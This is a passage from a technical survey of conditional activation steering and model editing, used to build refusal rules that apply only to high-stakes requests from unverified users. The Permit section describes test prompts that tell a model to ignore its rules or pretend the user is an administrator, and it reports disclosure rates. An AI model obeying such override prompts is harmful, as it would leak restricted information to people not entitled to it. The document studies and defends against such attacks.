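Here h is the activation, v the behaviour vector (the steering vector for refusal), α its strength and θ a threshold. The number s is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto a condition vector c (the part of h that lies along c). This equals |h · c| / (|h| |c|), so s depends on how closely h lines up with c, in either direction, but not on the length of h. In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through a function that squashes large values, which made the gate more predictable.

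### Finding the vectors and the threshold

To find the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 ordinary instructions and followed each with the opening words of 100 typical refusals and 100 typical helpful answers, giving 10,000 contrasting pairs. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the opening words and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most.

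The condition vector comes from the same procedure applied to prompts. Lee and colleagues used a language model to write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, and paired each with a random harmless instruction. For this vector, they averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Averaging this way suits a topic, which affects many words, but it could dilute a short user tag. A four-token tag in a 400-token prompt supplies only 1% of the average, although later tokens may carry some of the tag's information.

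A grid search then sets the gate. It tries different layers in the first half of the network, different thresholds, and both directions of comparison (s above θ or below it). It keeps the combination with the highest F1 on the training prompts:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false fires + missed cases)

The best settings differ greatly between models, so a developer who changes models has to repeat the search. For Hermes 2 Pro, the gate for harmful prompts opens when s is below 0.048 at layer 7, while for Zephyr it opens when s is above 0.558 at layer 2.

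The threshold search also depends on the mix of prompts. A gate that fires on 95% of prompts that meet the condition and 5% of those that don't has an F1 of 0.95 when half the prompts meet the condition. If only 1% do, its F1 is about 0.28, because false detections outnumber correct ones. Lee and colleagues searched on an even mix, which could give too loose a threshold for a rare condition.

CAST checks the condition once, as the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later step of the reply. In Hermes 2 Pro, CAST checks the condition at layer 7 and steers mostly at layers 17 to 24, so the vector cannot disturb the check.

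### Refusals with and without the gate

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table gives refusal rates for the original model, the model with the refusal vector always on, and the model with the gate.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: always on | Harmful: gated | Harmless: original | Harmless: always on | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
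| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100% | 90.7% | 0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |

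The gate kept most of the added refusals on harmful prompts, and raised refusals on harmless ones by at most 6.6 percentage points. But the harmless prompts were random everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. The test therefore gives little evidence about harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process, which a gate is most likely to get wrong.

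The refusal counts may also be too high. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a classifier labelled it one or if it contained any of a list of phrases, including "illegal", "harmful" and "consequences". A model that answered a harmful request but added a warning containing one of these phrases would have counted as refusing.

### OR and NOT, but no AND

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues also combined conditions. They rewrote ordinary instructions to be about sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning or health, and made a condition vector for each subject. An OR rule, such as one for refusing hate speech and legal questions, adds the refusal vector when either condition is met.

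Reversing the comparison with the threshold creates a NOT condition. A health assistant, for example, could refuse everything except health questions. This also worked on four subjects not used to build the gates, including gambling and malware. It worked better when the permitted subject was very different in meaning from the others, so restricting a model to hate speech was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions.

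The paper does not demonstrate AND, and the code printed in its appendix does not include it. When the grid search combines several layers, that code also uses OR, opening the gate as soon as one layer passes its threshold. In logic, OR and NOT are enough to build AND, because "A and B" means the same as "not (not A or not B)". Multiplying two gates is simpler:

h′ = h + f_A(s_A) f_B(s_B) α v

Each gate outputs 0 or 1, so the product is 1 only when both gates are open. Unlike in the additive score, a very alarming request cannot outweigh the fact that the user is verified, because neither gate can output more than 1.

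Suppose each gate opens on 95% of inputs that meet its condition and 5% of those that don't, and that the gates' errors are independent. The third column of the table shows how often the combined gate opens. The last column shows how often it opens when the service reads the user's status from the login, so only the domain gate makes errors.

| Case | Calculation for two gates | Two gates | Domain gate and login |
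|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 0.95 × 0.95 | 90.25% | 95% |
| Domain only | 0.95 × 0.05 | 4.75% | 0% |
| Unverified only | 0.05 × 0.95 | 4.75% | 5% |
| Neither | 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.25% | 0% |

When only one condition holds, the combined gate opens almost as often as the gate for the missing condition misfires, because the other gate is nearly always open. The combined gate also misses more inputs with each added condition. With five such gates, it opens on only 77% of inputs that meet all five conditions.

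A company that already knows who has logged in should use that fact directly, since no detector can do better. The domain is harder to detect because "high-stakes" covers several subjects. A developer might use five gates for subjects such as malware and drug dosing, join them with OR, and multiply the result by the login status. If each gate misfires independently on 5% of ordinary questions, at least one will open on about 23% of them, and the model would refuse those questions from users who haven't logged in. To keep that rate near 5%, each gate would have to misfire on only about 1% of ordinary questions.

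### When the gates make the same mistakes

Two gates that read the same activations are unlikely to make independent errors. If they open with probabilities p and q in a given case, and their decisions have correlation ρ, then

probability that both open = pq + ρ √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) )

With a correlation of 0.5, the combined gate opens on 92.6% of joint cases, slightly more than before. It also opens on 2.6% of cases where neither condition holds, ten times as many as before, because an unusual prompt can make both gates open wrongly. This kind of correlation makes little difference when exactly one condition holds, because the combined gate cannot open more often than the gate for the missing condition, which opens 5% of the time.

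A worse problem arises when one gate's error rate depends on the other condition. Suppose the user gate predicts the user's status from the text and opens on 5% of all requests from verified users. In the earlier traffic example, one in six of these requests is high-stakes, so the gate could average 5% by opening on 30% of the high-stakes requests and none of the ordinary ones. The combined gate would then open on 28.5% of engineers' exploit requests (0.95 × 0.30), six times the rate in the table. The developer should therefore measure each gate's error rate in each of the four cases.

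### Refusals that the gate did not cause

The rate at which a gate opens is also different from the rate at which the model refuses. If a gate opens on a share g of the inputs in one case, and its decisions are unrelated to what the model would have done anyway, then

refusal rate = g × (rate with steering) + (1 − g) × (rate without steering)

For the smaller Qwen model, this formula implies that the gate opened on about 83% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones. Two such gates would both open on about 69% of prompts that meet both conditions, so failing to open when they should would be a bigger problem than opening when they shouldn't.

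The formula also shows that a gate that only adds refusals cannot fix leakage from refusals the model already makes. Without steering, the same model refuses 45.8% of harmful prompts. If it refused verified engineers' exploit requests at that rate, an AND gate that opened on 4.75% of them would leave the refusal rate at about 48%, nearly all of it from the original model. The KL penalty described earlier also preserves existing refusals.

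Removing refusals requires a second rule, which subtracts the refusal vector when the domain is high-stakes and the user is verified. Lee and colleagues removed refusals on chosen subjects this way. However, when they removed some refusals and added others in the same model, the added refusals tended to become less reliable.

### Choosing the direction of steering

Later methods changed what the gate controls. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, used a gate to choose which of two opposite directions to steer a model in. The model had to judge whether arguments were logically valid, and models tend to accept invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable.

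The steering vector was built by contrasting correct answers with wrong ones. On Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, no fixed steering strength improved overall results. Steering in one direction made the models better at valid arguments, and the opposite direction made them better at invalid ones.

Their method, K-CAST, therefore stores the activations of labelled training arguments. For each new argument, it finds the stored examples with the most similar activations and takes a majority vote on whether the argument is valid. The vote sets the sign of the steering. The table compares K-CAST with an adapted version of CAST that uses two condition vectors. The content effect is the average gap in accuracy between believable and unbelievable arguments and between valid and invalid ones.

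| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Llama 3.2 3B, content effect | Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy | Qwen 2.5 3B, content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 77.8% | 17.5 | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The gain on Llama is large, but the gate depends on a vote on whether the argument is valid, which is the same question the model has to answer. The result may therefore mainly show that the activations contain a better answer than the model gives.

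Valentino and colleagues tested the voting method with only one condition, but it could also be useful for a joint rule. A developer could store examples from all four cases and label only those where both conditions hold as "refuse". The vote does not need a single straight boundary between the joint cases and the rest. Hänni and colleagues proved that such a boundary may not exist even when each condition has one. The developer would need to store many near misses, though, for the same reason that fine-tuning needs them.

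### Choosing which neurons to steer

A CAST gate adds the whole vector or none of it. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, added a gate for each neuron, by which they mean one number in the list of activations:

h′ = h + α g(h) (m₁ ⊙ m₂(h)) ⊙ v

Here g is a gate for the current token, such as CAST's, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The list m₁ is fixed in advance, with a 1 for each neuron whose values reliably differ between examples with and without the unwanted behaviour, and a 0 for the rest. The list m₂ changes at every step, with a 1 for each neuron whose current value is more probable under the distribution for unwanted text than under the one for acceptable text.

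Fereidouni and colleagues tried to reduce toxic text from two small models. They combined their gates with CAST and with DSAS, a method that scales the steering by the output of a trained detector. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering a score based on MMLU by more than 3%. These are the shares of toxic continuations:

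| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% |

The changing gate, m₂, accounted for most of the reduction in toxicity. With DSAS on Gemma, m₂ cut toxicity to 1.26% without the fixed gate. On Qwen, m₂ alone gave lower toxicity (1.86%) than both gates together.

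GAPS steers a neuron only when three gates all open, which is a logical AND. But all three gates test for signs of toxic text, and the experiment tests only that one condition. For a rule that combines several conditions, the benefit of GAPS is that steering by mistake does less damage, because it changes fewer activation values.

### Choosing how strongly to steer

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, trained gates that set the strength of steering at every layer:

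strength = w · h + b

Training changes only the list w and the number b. The aim was to control a reply's language and another trait together, such as answering humorously in Korean. The experiments covered 126 combinations on nine models. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and are low if the reply does poorly on either trait or on relevance.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed-strength vectors, added together | 49.6 |
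| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Gates trained separately did worse because each one received activations that the other vector had already changed. An AND gate can avoid this problem if both checks run before any steering, as they do in CAST. If the gates check the reply as the model writes it, a developer would have to train or tune them with the steering switched on.

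Steering also made the models less accurate. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, two Llama models averaged 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with the jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two fixed vectors. These experiments do not test a joint condition.

### When the service supplies the permission

*Permit* is closest to the running example, because what the model may reveal depends on both the user's permission and the information requested. The service provides the permission, so the method doesn't have to detect it.

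Its design rests on a finding about how permissions affect activations. When the researchers put different permission rules in the system prompt, most of the resulting change lay along a few directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 13 directions out of 3,584 captured 80% of it. The method therefore steers only within a small set of directions:

z = Rh

h′ = h + α Rᵀ (ψₖ(z) − z)

The matrix R reduces the activation h to a short list of numbers, z. The function ψₖ changes that list in a way learnt for permission k, and Rᵀ converts the change back to full size. In the offset version, ψₖ(z) = Wₖz + bₖ. The gated version multiplies each number in z by a learnt value between 0 and 1. The added parameters are about 0.002% of the model's size.

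The test data came from a simulated medical organisation with four job roles, including medical staff and accountants, and four permission levels per role. The table shows how often answers disclosed restricted information. It also gives the F1 score (1 is perfect) for information the user was allowed to see. ControlNet is an earlier method that also works on activations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, disclosed | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | Qwen 2.5 7B, disclosed | Qwen 2.5 7B, F1 |
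|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permission rules | 96.8% | 0.853 | 97.0% | 0.773 |
| Rules in the system prompt | 9.0% | 0.832 | 42.2% | 0.538 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 0.616 | 17.7% | 0.617 |
| *Permit*, offset | 0.0% | 0.828 | 2.5% | 0.804 |
| *Permit*, gated | 0.1% | 0.819 | 11.0% | 0.711 |

When the target behaviour is withholding, a disclosure counts as a miss. A system could avoid misses by withholding everything, but on Llama the offset version's answers still included 81.0% of the permitted facts, about the same as the 80.7% included with no permission rules.

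The researchers then added prompts that told the model to ignore its rules or pretend that the user was an administrator. Llama disclosed restricted information 14.0% of the time with rules in the system prompt and 1.0% of the time with the offset version. Much of the difference is probably because a user's claim cannot change which ψₖ the service applies. Like sudoLLM, the method gives no protection if the service assigns the wrong permission.

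### Why adding two vectors does not make an AND gate

A developer might hope to combine two conditions by adding two steering vectors:

h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂

This formula has no gate, so it steers every input towards both traits at once, whoever the user is and whatever the request.

A variant with gates would add half of the refusal vector for each condition that holds. Exploit requests from strangers meet both conditions and would get the full vector, while requests that meet only one would get half. Whether half the vector causes a refusal depends on how sharply the model responds to steering strength, so this variant is equivalent to the additive score and has the same risk of leakage.

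Adding vectors still matters when the target behaviour itself has several traits, such as refusing briefly and in the user's language. The evidence on how well it works is mixed. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons it can work poorly. Vectors can differ in length, so the longest dominates the sum. In one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, one trait's vector was 2.8 times as long as another's. Vectors can also point in partly opposite directions and partly cancel, as those for "concise" and "expert" did (cosine similarity −0.45).

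Ghasemi and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of the changes in the traits, counted as positive only if every trait improved. Simply adding vectors for two traits scored above zero in all six settings, with gains of 0.23 to 1.18 on a ten-point scale, but with three traits it scored below zero in three of the six. Their own method, which rotates the activations towards a combined direction, scored above zero throughout.

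Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made vectors for 36 writing styles and combined up to four at a time. They tried adding the vectors after removing their overlap, applying them at different layers, and averaging them in two ways. With every method, the styles became much weaker as the researchers combined more vectors.

The studies' results for rotation also conflict. In Gurgurov and colleagues' comparison, ORBIT averaged 48.2, slightly below simple addition at 49.6. It did better than addition when the reply had to be in English (77.9 against 70.6) but worse in six of the other eight languages. For simple addition, Gurgurov and colleagues added their vectors at every layer, so the effects can build up, while Ghasemi and colleagues chose the layer for each combination. Two vectors can evidently work together, but the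 result depends on the traits and on careful tuning.

### An AND between concepts

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, tested an operation that is actually called AND. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps some directions in the activations and weakens others. To build one, they collected activations from 100 pairs of sentences about a concept, such as positive and negative statements for sentiment. Directions in which those activations are large get a weight near 1, and the rest get a weight near 0. Two conceptors A and B combine as

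A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

where I is the matrix that changes nothing. If both conceptors give the same direction a weight of 0.9, the combined weight is 1 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 − 1) = 0.82. If one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1, the combined weight is 0.10. The operation therefore keeps only directions that matter to both concepts.

To test it, the researchers wrote 300 multiple-choice questions for each of two pairs of concepts. The four options expressed both concepts, only the first, only the second, or neither. They steered Gemma 2 2B and recorded the probability the model gave each kind of option. The numbers below are for the best settings found.

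| Pair of concepts | Overlap of their directions | "Both" option, no steering | "Both" option, with AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and sentiment | about 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Abortion and LGBTQ rights | about 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The effects are small. For politics and sentiment, the model did not choose the "both" option more often, while the probability of the politics-only option rose from 0.28 to 0.31. Keeping one concept while removing the other worked better. When the researchers steered towards abortion and away from LGBTQ rights, the probability of the abortion-only option rose from 0.20 to 0.27 and that of the LGBTQ-only option fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

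These four options are kinds of output rather than the four cases of a joint rule, and the same matrix acts on every question. The dependence on overlap would also suit the running example poorly, because a user's status and the subject of a request may share few directions.

### Compared with fine-tuning

The main advantage of a gate over fine-tuning is that a developer can see what it did, because the service can record whether each gate opened for each request. If the model refuses a verified engineer, the developer can tell from the log whether the user gate misfired or the model refused without any steering. If a fine-tuned model refused the same engineer, the developer would have no such record to explain why.

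Adjusting a gate is also quicker than retraining the model, and it avoids the risk of damaging the model's other abilities. If the model starts refusing ordinary questions, the developer can raise a threshold. To cover a new subject, the developer needs only a new condition vector. Lee and colleagues estimate that most of their experiments take under an hour to repeat, and their results stopped improving after a fairly small number of examples.

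However, the method needs access to the model's activations. A company that runs an open model has this access, but a customer who can only exchange text with a closed model does not, and would have to ask the provider to run the gate. The rule is also not stored in the weights, so anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the gate.

Fine-tuning has an advantage when the conditions are hard to tell apart, because training can change how the model represents them. A gate can use only the distinctions already present in the activations. If a defender's request and an attacker's request produce nearly the same activations, no threshold will separate them. A developer can check this before building anything by running matched prompts for all four cases through the model and seeing whether each gate's decision stays the same when only the other condition changes.

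## Editing a model within a limited scope

Researchers who edit a model to change a single fact, such as an actress's native language, have to define where the change should apply and test whether it spreads further. Developers have to do the same for a rule that applies only when several conditions hold together. Nearly all the evidence from model editing concerns facts rather than rules about users.

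Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, define a successful edit like this:

f′(x) = y*, if x is in scope

f′(x) = f(x), if x is out of scope

Here f is the original model, f′ the edited one and y* the new answer. Researchers check this with three scores. Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used for the edit. Generality is how often it does so for paraphrases. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also includes questions whose answers depend on the edited fact, so an edit that changes the US president should also change the answer about the president's son. Locality, also called specificity, covers prompts outside the scope:

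locality = average of 1[f′(x) = f(x)] over the out-of-scope test prompts

The bracket equals 1 if the two models agree and 0 if they don't. Low generality means misses, but low locality doesn't necessarily mean leakage. Any change to an unrelated answer lowers locality, while leakage counts only the unrelated answers that change to the edit's target answer. For example, if an edit meant to produce the answer "English" changes 10% of unrelated answers, and only a fifth of those become "English", locality is 90% but the edit has added only 2 percentage points of leakage.

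### Protecting other inputs when changing the weights

Most weight edits treat one matrix W in an MLP layer as a memory. The matrix receives a list of numbers called a key, k, and outputs a value, v = Wk. In the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", the editor takes the key at the last token of the name. It then searches for a value v* that would make the model say "English" instead of "French", and changes W so that the key produces v*. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give a simple form of this change for an early method called ROME:

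Δ = (v* − Wk₁) k₁ᵀ / (k₁ · k₁)

Here k₁ is the key of the edited fact. For any other input with key k, the layer's output changes by Δk, which is the intended change multiplied by

spread = (k₁ · k) / (k₁ · k₁)

The spread is 1 for a key identical to k₁ and 0 for a key at right angles to it. An input whose key partly overlaps with k₁ gets part of the change, even if the input is out of scope.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove this overlap for a chosen set of inputs. They first collect the keys of 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia and stack them as the columns of a matrix K₀. They then look for directions that these keys barely use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. With those eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U, the projection P = UUᵀ keeps the unused directions and deletes the rest. The editor then chooses Δ to minimise

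‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK₂‖²

where K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and new values of the current edits, and K₂ holds the keys of earlier edits. The first term installs the new facts, the second keeps the change small and the third protects the earlier edits. Finally, the editor adds ΔP to W. Since PK₀ is almost zero, (W + ΔP)K₀ is almost the same as WK₀, so the layer's output for the 100,000 facts barely changes. This set of unused directions is called the null space.

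The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false edits. MEMIT is an older method that only penalises changes to the protected facts. The last row comes from Suresh and Hariharan, and its scores after 2,000 edits were within 1.1 points of the original scores.

| Model | Prefers new answer, edit prompt | Prefers new answer, paraphrase | Prefers true answer, neighbouring fact |
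|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT, 2,000 edits | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 edits | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | 49.0% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

Each score compares two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. The last column is the usual specificity score for CounterFact. It doesn't follow the locality formula, under which an unedited model would score 100%.

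AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT, but specificity still fell by almost 22 points. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, so a neighbouring fact outside the sample can still overlap with an edit in the directions that P keeps. P also keeps a limited number of directions, which may be why the method broke down by 5,000 edits. GPT-J, an older model, broke down too but scored 97.8% on the edit prompts after 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan could not tell whether that recovery was real.

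The method's success also depends on the model's design. Although Gemma 2 2B learnt the word pairs well through fine-tuning, AlphaEdit's new answers won only 45.3% of the time on that model. Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a step after the MLP layer that rescales its output, which is missing from the method's mathematics.

### Detecting whether an input is in scope

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations only when a detector places the prompt within the scope of an edit. For each edit, a language model writes about 100 paraphrases of the prompt and, for some tests, questions that depend on the edited fact. The researchers record the final activation for each prompt, first on its own and then with added text that makes the model give the new answer. They then compute a mapping, h′ = Ah + b, that gives the first set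 of activations the same average and spread as the second.

The detector measures how far a new prompt's embedding (a numerical summary of the text) is from the centre μ of the edit's own prompts:

in scope if |e(x) − μ| < ε

The threshold ε trades generality against specificity. When Scialanga and colleagues varied it over 150 CounterFact edits, raising it brought more paraphrases into scope, but also more unrelated prompts, which then wrongly received the mapping. They chose 6.75 for CounterFact, and 5.5 and 5.3 for the two models on a second dataset, so an engineer can't simply reuse a threshold on new data.

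A good detector is not enough by itself. With the same detector but a fixed steering vector in place of the mapping, generality on Llama 2 7B fell from 82.0% to 40.7%.

### A fact is already a joint condition

An edit about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue should apply only if the question is about both her and a mother tongue. Editing a fact therefore involves two conditions, the subject and the relation, and a prompt can meet just one of them. CounterFact's neighbouring prompts keep the relation and change the subject. Scialanga and colleagues also tested prompts that keep the subject and change the relation. These are their results for Llama 2 7B, with one edit at a time. ActAdd adds a fixed steering vector.

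| Method | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Relation only | Subject only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.95% | 68.2% | 93.5% | 29.9% |
| ActAdd | 90.1% | 33.7% | 81.5% | 59.4% |
| SAKE | 97.7% | 82.0% | 85.6% | 56.9% |

The first two columns show how often the edit worked, and the last two show how well the model kept its old answers. With ROME, the model mostly kept them when a question shared only the relation with the edit, but not when it shared only the subject. The comparison is rough because the last column comes from a different dataset, where the researchers found some inconsistencies. Still, the spread formula predicts this pattern. ROME takes its key at the end of the subject's name, and that key is likely to be similar whatever the question asks about the subject. A test that used only neighbouring subjects would therefore make ROME look more precise than it is.

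Edited models show the same weakness when prompts are negated. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 edits with each of nine weight-editing methods, then added "not" to the test prompts. On one version of CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 95.6% of plain prompts and 73.1% of negated ones. For example, it completed both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The unedited model may already have given some of these negated answers, since "not English" is a natural thing to say about a French speaker. On another dataset, Wiki-CounterFact, the rates were 65.4% and 4.2%, so the failure is not universal.

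Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits link a name to an answer and largely ignore the words between them. Word order partly explains this. These models process text from left to right, so the key at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit supplies the same value in both cases, and only later processing can take account of the "not". Similarly, a weight edit attached to an exploit request cannot depend on a condition stated after the request, such as the tag "verified: yes".

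### Shared wording

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether edits spread to prompts that merely look similar. They made 2,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B and then asked it about facts the edits should not have changed. One set of prompts reused the wording of an edit with a different subject, and the other asked for the same facts in very different words.

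| Measure | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| An edited answer among the top 20 tokens | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| An edited answer among the top 50 tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| An edited answer among the top 100 tokens | 14.2% | 7.2% |

Shared wording made a change more likely, but about half of the prompts changed even without it. Most of the disturbance therefore seems to be general damage from 2,000 edits rather than leakage of particular answers. The first row may also overstate the harm, because it counts a model as changed if its answer starts with "the" instead of the name. The lower rows are closer to leakage as defined for joint rules. In those rows, the gap between prompts with and without shared wording is small in absolute terms but almost twofold in the top 50 and top 100, so a leakage test should also cover shared wording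 as an incidental feature.

### Edited moral judgements

*CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) tests model editing on moral judgements, which are less clear-cut than facts. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 edits, 300 for each of four ethical theories. One edit changes the last word of "Cheating on an exam illustrates dishonesty" to "creativity". Ripa and Davies applied five editing methods to GPT-2 XL and tested paraphrases of the action ("committing academic dishonesty") and of the linking verb ("showcases"). They also wrote ten neighbouring prompts per edit, where the old judgement should still hold. One of the methods, SERAC, uses a trained classifier to decide whether a prompt is in scope and sends prompts that are to a second model. Another, IKE, puts examples of the edit in the prompt.

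| Method | Edit prompt | Action reworded | Verb reworded | Shift on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.0009 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.0004 |
| SERAC | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.0000 |
| IKE | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.0027 |

ROME's edits again depended on the words that supplied the key. Here those words described the action, and rewording them made most of the edits fail.

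The excellent scores in the last column are weak evidence of locality. Ripa and Davies began with the standard formula, which gave every method the same perfect score, so they switched to the average change in a word's probability. A very unlikely word could become ten times more likely and the score would still be close to zero. They also describe their neighbouring prompts as limited.

### Text before the prompt

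An edit can also fail inside its scope. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, wrote short sentences to go before the prompts for 21,782 CounterFact edits. For an edit that turns Michael Jordan from a basketball player into a soccer player, the sentence might mention basketball itself or something related to it, such as FIBA, the sport's governing body. They counted an edit as successful only if the reply contained the new answer and left out the old one. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the success rates were:

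| Text before the prompt | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |
| Names something related to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Names the new answer | 93.6% | 95.1% |

CoRE, the paper's own method, computes each edit with several openings in front of the prompt and penalises differences between the resulting activations. The scoring is strict, since a reply that mentions basketball only in passing counts as a failure, but the drop is too large to ignore.

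The distraction was worse when the text came from the user. In a separate test with shorter replies, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5% when sentences related to the old answer appeared as plain text and 73.9% when they appeared in a user's message. With random sentences in the user's message, the rate was 87.4%, so the subject of the text mattered more than its presence. A real exploit request often follows several messages about ordinary programming, so a test that contains only the request could miss many failures.

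### Edits with an explicit "if"

The nearest thing to editing with a written joint condition is an older experiment on a small model. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, corrected T5-large, which they had trained to label reviews as positive or negative. Each correction has the form "if c, then q", such as "If food is described as weird, then label is negative". The corrected output is

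g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

The gate g estimates the probability that condition c is true of the review x, I is the prediction made using q, and f is the original prediction. Murty and colleagues trained the gate on template sentences, each paired with conditions that applied and conditions that didn't. They also used invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so that the model had to use the correction to predict the right label.

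The example condition is in effect two conditions, because the review must be about food and must call it weird. The tests included near misses such as "The waiter was weird" and "The tacos were not weird". The model always gave the right label when the condition held and always kept its original prediction when it did not. With the correction placed in front of the review instead, these rates were 68.7% and 63.8%, respectively. On real restaurant reviews that praised the food but not the service, or the reverse, corrections about one of the two raised the share of reviews given the intended label from 52.1% to 79.6%. Where the condition was false, 99.4% of predictions stayed the same.

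These are strong results for a task with two labels and short, simple conditions. They don't show that a gate could judge whether a long request is high-stakes. Both parts of the condition also concern the content of the review, not who wrote it.

### What a joint scope would require

No published experiment seems to have edited a current language model so that its output changes only when the user and the request each meet a condition. Standard tests would not show whether such an edit had worked. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have traditionally measured locality on unrelated prompts. Tests on unrelated prompts or neighbouring facts do not show how the model responds when a verified engineer sends the request that the edit covers.

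A short calculation shows how AlphaEdit could fail here. Suppose that a layer's key is a plain sum of a common part c, a part d for a high-stakes domain and a part u for an unverified user. The keys for the four cases are then c + d + u, c + d, c + u and c. A developer who wants no leakage would add the last three to K₀. But

c + d + u = (c + d) + (c + u) − c

so a change that has no effect on the three protected keys has no effect on the joint one either, and the edit cannot work at all. It becomes possible only if the joint key has an extra part that appears when both conditions hold, such as the output of the ReLU unit described earlier. Real keys may well contain one, and the developer can check by measuring how much of the joint key is left after multiplying it by P.

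SAKE's detector has a different problem. Suppose strangers' exploit requests lie up to 6 units from the centre, and changing the tag from "unverified" to "verified" moves a prompt by 2. A threshold just above 6 catches all the strangers' requests, but it also catches the engineer's version of every request within 4 units of the centre. A short tag probably moves an embedding less than a change of subject does, which is another reason to read the user's status from the login.

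An experiment to fill the gap could start with facts, since exact answers can be checked without a judge. One edit might make a model name Lyon as the capital of France only when the prompt has the tag "source: novel", and a second might make it name Kraków as the capital of Poland only when the tag is "source: film". The tester would run all four cases for each rule, plus the mismatched pairs, such as the film tag with the question about France. The results should include the rate of the new answer and the locality score for each case, because an edited model could avoid saying "Lyon" in the wrong place but still change the answer in some other way.

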